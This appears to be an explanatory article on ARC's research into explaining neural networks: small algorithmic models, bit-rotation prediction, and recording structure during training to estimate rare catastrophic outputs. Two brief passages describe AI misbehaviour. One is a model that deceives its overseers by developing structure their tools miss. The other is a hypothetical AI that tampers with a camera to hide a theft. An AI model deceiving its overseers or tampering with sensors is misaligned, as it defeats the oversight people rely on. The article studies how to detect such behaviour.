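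The number of outputs a model had to be given before it could predict the rest almost perfectly grew as the square root of the modulus, so a modulus four times as large required twice as many. If this trend continued to a modulus of 2^64, a common size in practice, a model would need about four billion outputs. Training also became harder as the modulus grew, and from 2^20 upwards the models learned only if their training data also included sequences with smaller moduli.

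Tao and Barkeshli also found that the models' internal representations of the integers formed clusters, and that the numbers in each cluster had the same bits up to rotation. With four bits, for example, 0001, 0010, 0100 and 1000 would belong together. These clusters make sense for a generator that rotates bits, and they help explain how a model could apply what it had learned from small moduli to larger ones. But they only describe how the models represent numbers, and most of the prediction algorithm remains unexplained.

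### Small models that nobody fully understands

Very small networks should be easy to explain if size were the main obstacle. In 2026 ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of trained models with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple algorithmic tasks. Some read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest.

The largest model that ARC thought it more or less fully understood has four hidden neurons and 32 parameters, and handles lists of three numbers. ARC also put substantial effort into a model with 16 hidden neurons that handles lists of ten numbers, but did not fully understand it. That model has only 432 parameters: 16 for reading a number, 256 for updating the neurons and 160 for producing the answer. At 32 bits each, they take up about a fortieth as much space as the gate list of a random circuit with 128 wires and 16,384 gates.

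ARC wants an explanation of the 432-parameter model to let us estimate how often the model is right at least as efficiently as we could by running it on random lists. A person could understand the model's rough strategy and still fall well short of this standard. A comparable standard is easy to meet for a much larger random circuit, because a constant guess is usually very accurate. The small trained model is harder to explain because its weights work together in ways that a general statistical approximation doesn't capture.

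### Recording structure during training

Cryptographic constructions can hide structure in a network's weights so that no efficient algorithm can find it. Nobody knows whether ordinary training ever does anything similar. The recurring features in GPT-2 suggest that at least some learned structure is easy to find. AlgZoo shows that a network can be hard to explain even when nobody has tried to hide how it works. A model that had learned to deceive its overseers would be more worrying, because training could then favour structure that the overseers' tools miss.

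ARC wants a method that works even in the worst case, so it proposes to record structure as training adds it. In its "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle, a random seed fixes the initial weights and the choice of data, and the training algorithm turns that seed into trained weights. A second algorithm gets the same seed, follows the training step by step and writes the advice in about the time training takes. If this doubled the total computation, ARC would consider it a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

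The advice could be valuable even if it were simple. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold, and each holds for one output in a million. If the advice shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million runs, whereas observing one catastrophe would take about 10^18.

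The general form of the advice is much less clear. ARC's example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed completely determine its weights, so the weights have a very short description, but using it would require repeating the training. ARC's best guess is that advice should be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. It admits that it has neither a catalogue of the kinds of structure a network can contain nor a good way to encode them. ARC's earlier post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* called finding explanations a natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk, because there was no simple reason to think it would be feasible.

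Another objection is that it is unclear what the explainer should look for. Language models spend most of their training learning to predict text, long before anyone asks whether a particular action is safe, so the advice would have to be general enough to answer later questions. The explainer might also go deeper than the model does. A model may learn that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two, and an explainer that rewarded unified explanations could waste computation rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity.

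ARC now thinks it can avoid deciding which facts deserve an explanation. The advice would describe the structure of the whole network, and the estimator would handle the remaining unstructured details using its own computing time, as it does for random networks. This makes the goal clearer but more ambitious, since the advice must cover everything training put into the weights.

Some behaviour also depends on things outside the network. A model may run code, search the internet or hire people, and its weights don't fully describe any of these. A natural shortcut is to explain the model's behaviour by its goals, just as we expect a shop to have food because its staff are competent and stocking the shelves is their job. Explaining an AI system this way can be dangerous. Suppose a system guards a diamond, and we say the diamond keeps appearing on camera because the system is competent and wants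 it to appear there. That explanation is equally true if the diamond is gone and the system has tampered with the camera.
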